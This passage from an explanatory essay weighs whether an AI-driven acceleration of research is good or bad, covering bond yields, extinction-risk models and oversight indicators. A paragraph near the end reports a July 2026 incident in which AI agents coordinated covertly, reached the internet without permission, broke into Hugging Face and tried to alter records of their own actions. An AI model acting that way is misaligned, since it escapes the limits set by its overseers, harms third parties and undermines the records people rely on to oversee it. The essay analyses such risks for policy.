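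Investors who expect extinction also have little reason to act on it. A bet against bonds pays off if other investors become frightened and rates rise before extinction, but nobody can collect afterwards. Otherwise, these investors can only borrow money and spend it now, and lenders limit how much an individual can borrow. If only a few investors hold extreme views, prices may barely reflect those views.

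The formula also treats everyone as one average person. If AI made the owners of a few companies rich while most workers feared for their jobs, many people would save more, and interest rates could fall even as the economy grew faster.

### How bonds reacted to new models

If the release of an AI model convinces investors that an AI-driven boom or catastrophe is closer, long-term bond yields should rise. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by looking at yields on American bonds around major model releases in 2023 and 2024.

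Bond yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. The largest movements were in long-term bonds, where beliefs about the distant future should matter most. Yields on inflation-protected government bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation. In the economists' model, this means investors came to expect slower consumption growth, or thought extreme outcomes less likely, or both.

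The study covered few releases, and other economic news arrived in the same weeks, so it is hard to attribute such a long fall in yields to AI. Prices also respond to how a release compares with expectations, so even an impressive model could have disappointed investors who expected a better one. Yields could also have fallen because people feared losing work and saved more, and the study can't easily distinguish that fear from doubts about AI. The fall still counts against the view that investors were steadily coming to expect an imminent transformation in those two years. The study doesn't show how they saw the much stronger models of 2026.

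Klement reports that some officials at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, have argued that AI's productivity gains justify lower interest rates. This is compatible with Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's argument, which is about long-term real rates. Higher productivity can hold down inflation for a while, which gives a central bank room to cut its short-term rate, even if expectations of lasting growth push long-term real rates up.

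### Could share prices separate the two cases?

Fast growth and extinction affect companies differently, so share prices might provide the information that interest rates lack. If dividends grow as fast as the economy and shares carry no extra risk, the dividend yield (a year's dividends as a percentage of the share price) equals the interest rate minus the growth rate. The table also includes a second assumption, that each doubling of consumption adds half as much well-being as the last, which makes growth count twice in the interest-rate formula.

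| | Interest rate, each doubling adds the same | Dividend yield | Interest rate, each doubling adds half as much | Dividend yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times (2% growth) | 3% | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| 10% growth | 11% | 1% | 21% | 11% |
| 8% yearly chance of extinction | 11% | 9% | 13% | 11% |

If each doubling adds the same well-being, investors can tell rapid growth from a serious risk of extinction by share prices alone. Rapid growth leaves the dividend yield at 1%, because higher future dividends exactly offset the higher interest rate. A serious risk of extinction raises the yield ninefold, so share prices fall by nearly 90%. If each doubling adds half as much well-being as the one before, share prices fall by about 73% in both cases. An investor who knew people's preferences could still tell the two cases apart by also looking at interest rates, but economists don't agree on those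 preferences.

Real share prices are harder to interpret. Shares carry risk, profits can grow at a different pace from the economy, and new companies may take business from listed ones. A rise in the shares of AI companies may mean only that investors expect those companies to capture more of the economy's ordinary profits. A broad fall in share prices together with a sharp rise in long-term real rates would be more worrying than either alone, but fears of government default or much tighter monetary policy could produce the same pattern.

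### How much risk would faster growth justify?

Suppose optimists are right about growth and pessimists are right that AI carries some risk of extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones, one of the economists who measured the fall in research productivity, asks how much risk would be worth taking. In his simplest example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and brings a 1% chance of extinction each year, and society chooses when to stop using it.

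The answer depends on what a year of life is worth. Charles Jones estimates, from what people pay to avoid small risks of death, that it is worth about six times a year's average consumption. Another year of AI then adds 10% of a year's consumption and loses 1% of six times that amount, or 6%, so it is worth continuing. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption. Society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the gain and the loss are then equal.

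If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, people should continue for 40 years, with consumption rising 55-fold and a total extinction risk of about one in three. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a total risk of about 4%. Both calculations use the same growth rate and annual risk, and differ only in how much well-being extra consumption adds.

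Under the first assumption, an infinitely rich economy would justify any risk short of certain death. Under the second, well-being can rise to at most one-sixth above its present level, so people should accept a risk of at most one in seven.

Longer lives change the result, as Charles Jones also finds. If AI cured diseases, people would weigh a risk to their lives against more years of life, so they could accept some risk even if they cared little about getting richer. The table shows the largest one-off risk of extinction that a person should accept for each benefit. Its figures come from a separate but similar calculation, which assumes 2% growth, 1% impatience and a 1% yearly chance of dying without AI.

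| Benefit of AI | Each doubling adds the same | Each doubling adds half as much |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rises from 2% to 10% | 36% | 5% |
| Yearly chance of dying falls by half | 28% | 26% |
| Both | 59% | 29% |

Under the second assumption, a person would reject the median researcher's 10% risk if AI brought only growth, but accept it if AI also halved death rates. This comparison assumes that the benefits are certain if extinction doesn't happen, but AI might bring neither fast growth nor longer lives. The survey's 10% also includes permanent disempowerment, which could leave people alive in a world they don't control.

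Choosing between AI now and no AI ever also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Suppose AI would speed up growth and prevent deaths, but carries a 10% risk of extinction today. On the first assumption, waiting ten years is not quite worthwhile even if it removes the risk entirely, because the lost growth and avoidable deaths slightly outweigh the benefit of removing it. On the second, waiting ten years is worthwhile if it cuts the risk to about 5%. But these figures include only the interests of people alive now. If the lives of later generations also matter, extinction is a far greater loss than a ten-year delay, and the case for waiting becomes much stronger on either assumption.

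## How to tell a good acceleration from a bad one

In the cases so far, the size of the speed-up is a poor guide to whether it did good or harm.

| Case | Speed-up | What limited it | Who gained and who lost | What people could know beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Weapons crossed the Atlantic about 24 times faster; speed-up of the research unknown | Range of rockets | States with missiles gained; leaders had much less warning of an attack | The jump itself, from the rising speed of rockets |
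| Atomic bomb, 1938–1945 | Project: unknown, for lack of a baseline | Making fissile material | The United States gained a weapon; two bombs killed more than 100,000 people | Almost nothing before 1939; the main dangers by March 1940 |
| Penicillin, 1928–1944 | Project: unknown, for lack of a baseline | Mass production | Patients gained | That the drug was promising, but not which production method would work |
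| Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine, 2020 | Project: about 4-fold against the record, 11- to 16-fold against typical times | Trials, then manufacturing | Vaccinated people gained, first in countries that had ordered early | That the spike protein was a good target, but not that mRNA would succeed |
| Mathematics, autumn 2026 | Projects: very large for some famous problems; field: unknown | Understanding the proofs | Users of the results and AI companies gained; some earlier research lost value | That AI was improving fast, though forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis nine years later |
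| AI research, 2026 | Staff productivity: about 4-fold by Anthropic employees' own estimate; field: unknown | Computing power for experiments, and tasks AI cannot do | Whichever company is ahead gains most | Much of what matters, but only inside the companies |
| Software security, 2026 | Firefox repairs: about 17-fold in one month | Maintainers' time, and installing patches | Firefox users gained; users of many open-source programs are still waiting | That many organisations install patches slowly |

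The atomic bomb and penicillin differed in their effects, though each took about two and a half years from the push for production to the result, and the same wartime agency supported both. In 2026 the same family of AI models found flaws in Firefox and in other open-source programs. Mozilla soon repaired hundreds of the flaws in Firefox, but most of those in the other programs remained unrepaired. Neither the pace nor the tool explains these differences.

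### Does faster progress mean more danger?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons would have been one if anybody could have made them from ordinary materials. Bostrom hypothesises that continued invention will eventually produce such a technology, which will very probably devastate civilisation unless the world first becomes much better at policing individuals and at cooperation between states. Policing that strict would also be useful to a tyrannical government.

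The urn metaphor seems to imply that pace makes no difference. One commenter in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* interprets it to mean that people who draw faster reach the same black ball sooner, but the total risk stays the same.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster progress may even lower the total risk. They start with dangers that come from having a technology, as the danger of nuclear war comes from having the weapons. The total then depends on how long the world spends at each level of technology:

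X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Here δ(A) is the risk of catastrophe per year at technology level A, dA/dt is the pace of progress, and the chance of survival is e^(−X). Suppose the world must pass through a stage where the risk is 0.1% a year. If that takes a century, the total risk is about 9.5%. At ten times the pace, it takes ten years and the total risk is about 1%. If progress stopped at that stage for good, the total risk would reach 63% after a thousand years and keep rising towards certainty.

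Their other reason is that richer people will give up more consumption for safety, for the same reason as in Charles Jones's calculation. The yearly risk first rises with technology and then falls, a pattern the economists call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar one proposed for pollution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes the point that faster growth can make each year riskier and still reduce the number of risky years.

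Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a simulation in which the risk is 0.1% a year today, rises for about 25 years and then falls. Humanity's long-run chance of survival is about 65%, and a sudden leap of ten years' progress raises it by 0.7 percentage points. They chose some inputs to make the example clear, so the 65% is not a forecast.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Each doubling of consumption adds less well-being than the one before. If each adds the same, the yearly risk falls too slowly and catastrophe is certain in the end.
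- New technology makes it possible to reduce risk without consuming less.
- Governments eventually buy as much safety as people's preferences justify.
- Protection speeds up along with danger.
- Most of the risk comes from having technologies, and little from the act of developing them.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves show how much the fourth assumption matters. In their example, the yearly risk equals the level of dangerous technology multiplied by people's exposure to it, and exposure falls as 1/(1 + t)², where t is calendar time. If dangerous technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the total risk is finite and humanity may survive. If acceleration is asymmetric, so that dangerous technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5 while exposure falls no faster, the total risk is infinite and survival is impossible.

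The last assumption fails if drawing the ball is itself the dangerous act. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the pace of progress raised to the power ζ. Stopping completely is then always safest. If policy does not change, making the same progress ten times faster multiplies the total risk by 10^(ζ − 1). With ζ = 1 the total stays the same, as in the simple reading of the urn. With ζ = 0.5 it falls to about a third, and with ζ = 1.5 it roughly triples. A value above 1 is plausible if the same few experts have to examine many new inventions at once. A value below 1 is plausible if one safeguard covers many experiments, as is sometimes the case. For example, testing sewage for new pathogens protects against accidents at every laboratory, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

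The philosopher David Thorstad objected that the 2020 version of the model tied risk to consumption, while the most worrying risks probably come from technology (*Summary: High Risk, Low Reward*). The 2024 version ties risk to technology, which answers that objection. A more serious objection is that the model assumes whoever controls the economy wants people to survive. If AI systems with other aims took control first, they might never spend the growing wealth on human safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also acknowledge researchers' arguments that governments spend far too little on preventing extinction.

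In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the pace of progress that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and could easily be fast. Whether a century of progress in a decade would exceed that pace depends on how well protection keeps up with it, which must be assessed separately for each technology.

### Choosing what to speed up

Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues argued in 2022 that funders and governments should bring forward technologies that reduce risk and delay those that increase it, a policy known as differential technological development. Risk-reducing technologies include those that make a dangerous technology safer, protect people from it or replace it.

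The usual objection is that nobody can tell in advance which research is dangerous. Before 1939, for example, even Szilard, who was looking for a nuclear chain reaction, began with the wrong elements. Forethought concedes that someone in 1925 who tried hard to predict the next century's main challenges would have missed many of them.

However, foresight sometimes works. Biologists described the danger of mirror bacteria at least a decade before anyone was likely to make them. Some defences also work without a correct prediction, as an air filter does against a virus that nobody has identified. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against delaying research that only might be dangerous than against funding broad protection.

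Six questions help to apply these ideas to a particular acceleration.

### Does protection depend more than harm on slow physical work?

People can usually tell in advance whether the harm or the defence will depend on slow physical work, because they know the steps even when they don't know the exact threat. A vaccine needs factories and staff, while a virus spreads by itself. Forethought notes that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar, and that a swarm currently costs much less to build than to defend against. With the atomic bomb, the harm depended on the slow physical work. Other countries needed their own industrial plants to build one, which helped delay its spread.

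The test should cover any step that AI cannot speed up, including human attention, and ask whether protection depends on such steps more than harm does. Counting only physical steps is too narrow, because thousands of open-source software flaws have waited for a person to write a patch. The broader test applies to both biology and open-source software, and also to Firefox, where Mozilla had more than 100 people working on the slow step.

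### Which arrives first, the danger or the defence?

This has an answer in advance only for dangers that somebody has already imagined. For the rest, the order becomes clear during the acceleration.

AI itself could change the order in either direction. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI that predicts when and how someone might attack with a biological or nuclear weapon. If forecasting is easier to automate than help with making weapons, defenders will be stronger at every level of danger. But research on AI safety may be harder to speed up than research on AI's abilities, because its success is harder to measure, especially if an AI system hides its misbehaviour. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, cited in the same online discussion as the urn, similarly thinks that work on unsafe general AI is easier to divide among many people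 than work on safe AI, and gains more from extra computing power. Neither claim has been measured well enough to settle the matter.

A defence that arrives first can also create danger. Forethought points out that a nuclear state with effective missile defences could attack without fear of retaliation. A rival that expected this might strike before the defences were ready. Air filters don't carry this risk, because they don't help their owner attack anyone.

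### Can a mistake be reversed?

It is often clear in advance whether a technology's harms could be reversed. Programmers can replace a faulty patch and regulators can stop a vaccine trial, but nobody could remove a mirror bacterium that had spread through the soil.

Mistakes about power are harder to judge, because whoever benefits from one may be able to stop others from correcting it. Forethought gives the example of Russia, which expanded about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons, and is still powerful today largely because of that territory. A company or country that reached the resources of the solar system first might likewise turn a brief technical lead into a lasting one.

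Faster development also makes mistakes harder to reverse. If people need five years to notice and correct a mistake, a tenfold acceleration brings fifty years' worth of other technology in the meantime, and some of it will depend on the mistake.

### How many actors hold the capability?

Observers can count how many actors have a technology during the acceleration if those actors don't hide it, and can estimate the number in advance from how quickly similar technologies spread. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. Openly available AI models trail the best closed ones by about four months.

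The safest number of holders depends on the capability. If each group able to make a devastating pathogen has a 0.1% chance of using it in a given year, the yearly risk is 1% with ten such groups and 63% with a thousand. But if a capability lets its owner dominate everyone else, a single holder is the most dangerous. Chan and colleagues argue that checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while no one can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. Nuclear weapons are harder to classify, since scholars disagree about whether their spread has made war less likely.

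AI that can do research raises both problems, and experts disagree about how widely companies will share it. Not wanting to help competitors came up as a reason for secrecy in 12 of Field and colleagues' 25 interviews, and the need for revenue came up as a reason for public release in ten.

### Do people still control the AI systems doing the research?

Only evidence gathered during the acceleration can answer this, and a well-hidden loss of control might become visible only afterwards.

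In July 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents a set of security tests to complete in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. People found out about this incident, but agents that alter their records could hide a later failure.

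Chan, Padarath and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can narrow the gap by giving researchers more time to check results. AI systems also keep detailed logs, and companies can monitor them constantly, which human staff would not accept. But the gap can widen even while oversight improves. A team that runs 100 experiments a week might review them all. If AI then lets it run 1,000 a week but review only 300, 70% will go unreviewed.

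### Can institutions decide in the time left?

People know in advance how long a decision normally takes, but they often learn only afterwards how much time they had left to make it. American federal agencies had 180 days to start meeting the new deadlines for software security patches, which is longer than the four months by which open AI models trail closed ones.

Institutions can sometimes hurry, as European regulators did when they accepted vaccine data in instalments. Fast progress might also push governments to act on problems they had ignored, or lead them to pass bans that are too broad or impossible to enforce. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare their responses and activate them when the evidence justifies it. This makes the decision faster, though somebody still has to recognise the evidence.

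### Most proposed indicators measure speed

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 indicators for AI research, which fall into four groups:

| What the indicators can show | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Only how much research AI does or how fast AI improves | Computing power needed for a given test score; how companies divide computing power among activities; computing's share of research spending |
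| The same, and whether safety research keeps up | AI's scores on research tasks; trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams; staff surveys |
| The same, and something about oversight | AI's part in high-stakes decisions; how researchers spend their time; number and performance of researchers; what AI may do without approval |
| Only oversight | Tests of whether monitoring catches sabotage; tests for harmful tendencies; defects in AI's work; real attempts by AI to subvert research |

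Ten of the 14 metrics track the extent of automation. Three of those ten can also show direction, but only if companies report safety research separately from other research. The last group concerns human control. None of the metrics covers what happens outside the companies, such as whether hospitals have a treatment or computer owners have installed a patch.

Some indicators are ambiguous on their own. A company might hire more researchers even just before full automation, because AI makes each of them more valuable. Recorded attempts at subversion could fall because AI behaves better or because it hides them better. Indicators are more informative in combination. For example, if AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while its work contains more defects at the same level of review, the danger is probably growing.

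The record of defects comes closest to showing whether an acceleration is good or bad, because it includes how long each defect took to find. It is also one of the hardest records to collect. People disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and existing checks may catch human errors more reliably than AI errors.

### What would show direction

The same idea works outside AI companies. For any new danger, measure how long the dangerous capability takes to spread beyond its first responsible holders, and how long it takes to protect most of the people exposed to it. The difference could be called the protection margin:

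protection margin = time to spread − time to protect

A positive margin means that protection arrives first. If hacking skills take four months to spread, Mozilla had a margin of about three months for the hundreds of flaws it fixed within a month, provided users installed the update promptly. Seven in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects had no known patch after nearly seven months, so on the same assumption their margin is already negative. A measure of AI's hacking ability would not distinguish the good result from the worrying one, because the same technology produced both.

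Each of the six questions has a possible measurement:

| Question | Possible measurement |
|---|---|
| Slow work | Share of the time to protection that goes to steps AI has not sped up |
| Order of arrival | Protection margin |
| Reversal | Time from a mistake to its correction, and the share of mistakes never corrected |
| Number of actors | How many organisations have the capability, and who could stop each of them |
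| Human control | Time from an AI system's unauthorised action to its discovery |
| Institutions | Time from clear evidence to a binding decision, compared with the time between new AI models |

These suggestions would need testing. The main technical risk is leaving out unfinished cases. An average that counts only repaired flaws, as the two-week figure for open-source patches probably did, can look good while the backlog grows. It is safer to report the share of people protected after one month, six months and a year.

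Years without a disaster are weak evidence that the risk is low. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2%, there is still an 82% chance of ten years without one. Delays in responding to incidents are easier to measure because every small incident provides an example, although a system that handles small incidents quickly could still fail in a large one. Interest rates don't help distinguish a good acceleration from a bad one, since they should rise whether investors expect a boom or a catastrophe.

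### Steering depends on these answers

Some proposals to steer AI require more knowledge of its direction than others. Reporting requirements need the least, because their purpose is to gather that knowledge. Chan and colleagues discuss, as one option, a limit on how far AI's abilities may rise in a given period. This would also work without a forecast of which inventions are dangerous, but it would delay cures as well as weapons.

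To use subsidies well, a government needs to know more about which work will be beneficial. Chan and colleagues suggest tax incentives, computing time, prizes and promises to buy the finished product for work such as treatments for neglected diseases. Those treatments are an easy choice because their benefit is clear. Money for AI that finds software flaws could help attackers or defenders, so a government would do better to pay for completed repairs.

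In *Steering Technological Progress*, a March 2026 working paper, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz consider a different aim, which is to favour inventions that raise the demand for workers over those that replace them. Early evidence could mislead here too, because a tool can make workers more valuable while it does part of their job, then replace them once it does all of it.

A requirement to stop when safeguards fail depends most on good measurement. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except one it favours. Setting the measurement and the threshold in advance, and having an independent party check them, would make such favouritism harder.

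### More than two outcomes

The contrast between a very good and a very bad acceleration may be misleading. Forethought thinks that many separate decisions will shape the result, including who controls AI armies, who owns resources in space and what rights, if any, digital minds should have. Some of these decisions will come before AI is capable and trustworthy enough to help. Others, such as agreements to share power, may be possible only before anyone has won. Forethought therefore argues against what it calls the "all or nothing" view, in which everything depends on aligning AI, or making its goals match human interests. In that view, humanity permanently loses power if alignment fails, and AI solves the remaining problems if it succeeds.

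Suppose there are ten such decisions, each independent and with a 90% chance of going well. The chance that all ten go well is 35%. There is a 39% chance that exactly one goes badly and a 26% chance that two or more do. A world where just one goes badly could, for example, be rich, peaceful and free but still mistreat vast numbers of digital minds.

But the decisions are not really independent. A regime that controlled every army could make most of the other decisions itself, and extinction would settle all of them. The all-or-nothing view is therefore partly right about a few decisions, but the rest matter more than it implies.

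Other researchers doubt there will be a sudden turning point. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, so its good and bad effects would appear at different times in different industries. Most of the people Field and colleagues interviewed also described gradual progress from AI assistants to AI that carries out whole projects, although many expected faster change after that. Chan and colleagues think AI could far surpass people in mathematics and hacking long before it does so generally, which would give society more time to respond. The past century's technological progress was also mixed, bringing much better medicine and food production along with nuclear weapons and industrial animal farming.

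Gradual change could still end in an extreme outcome. Forethought describes how people might voluntarily hand one task after another to more competent AI systems until humans had little influence left, without any single step looking like a catastrophe. A ministry could easily take back a task in the first year, while the staff who used to do it were still there, but twenty years later it might have nobody who knew how to do it.
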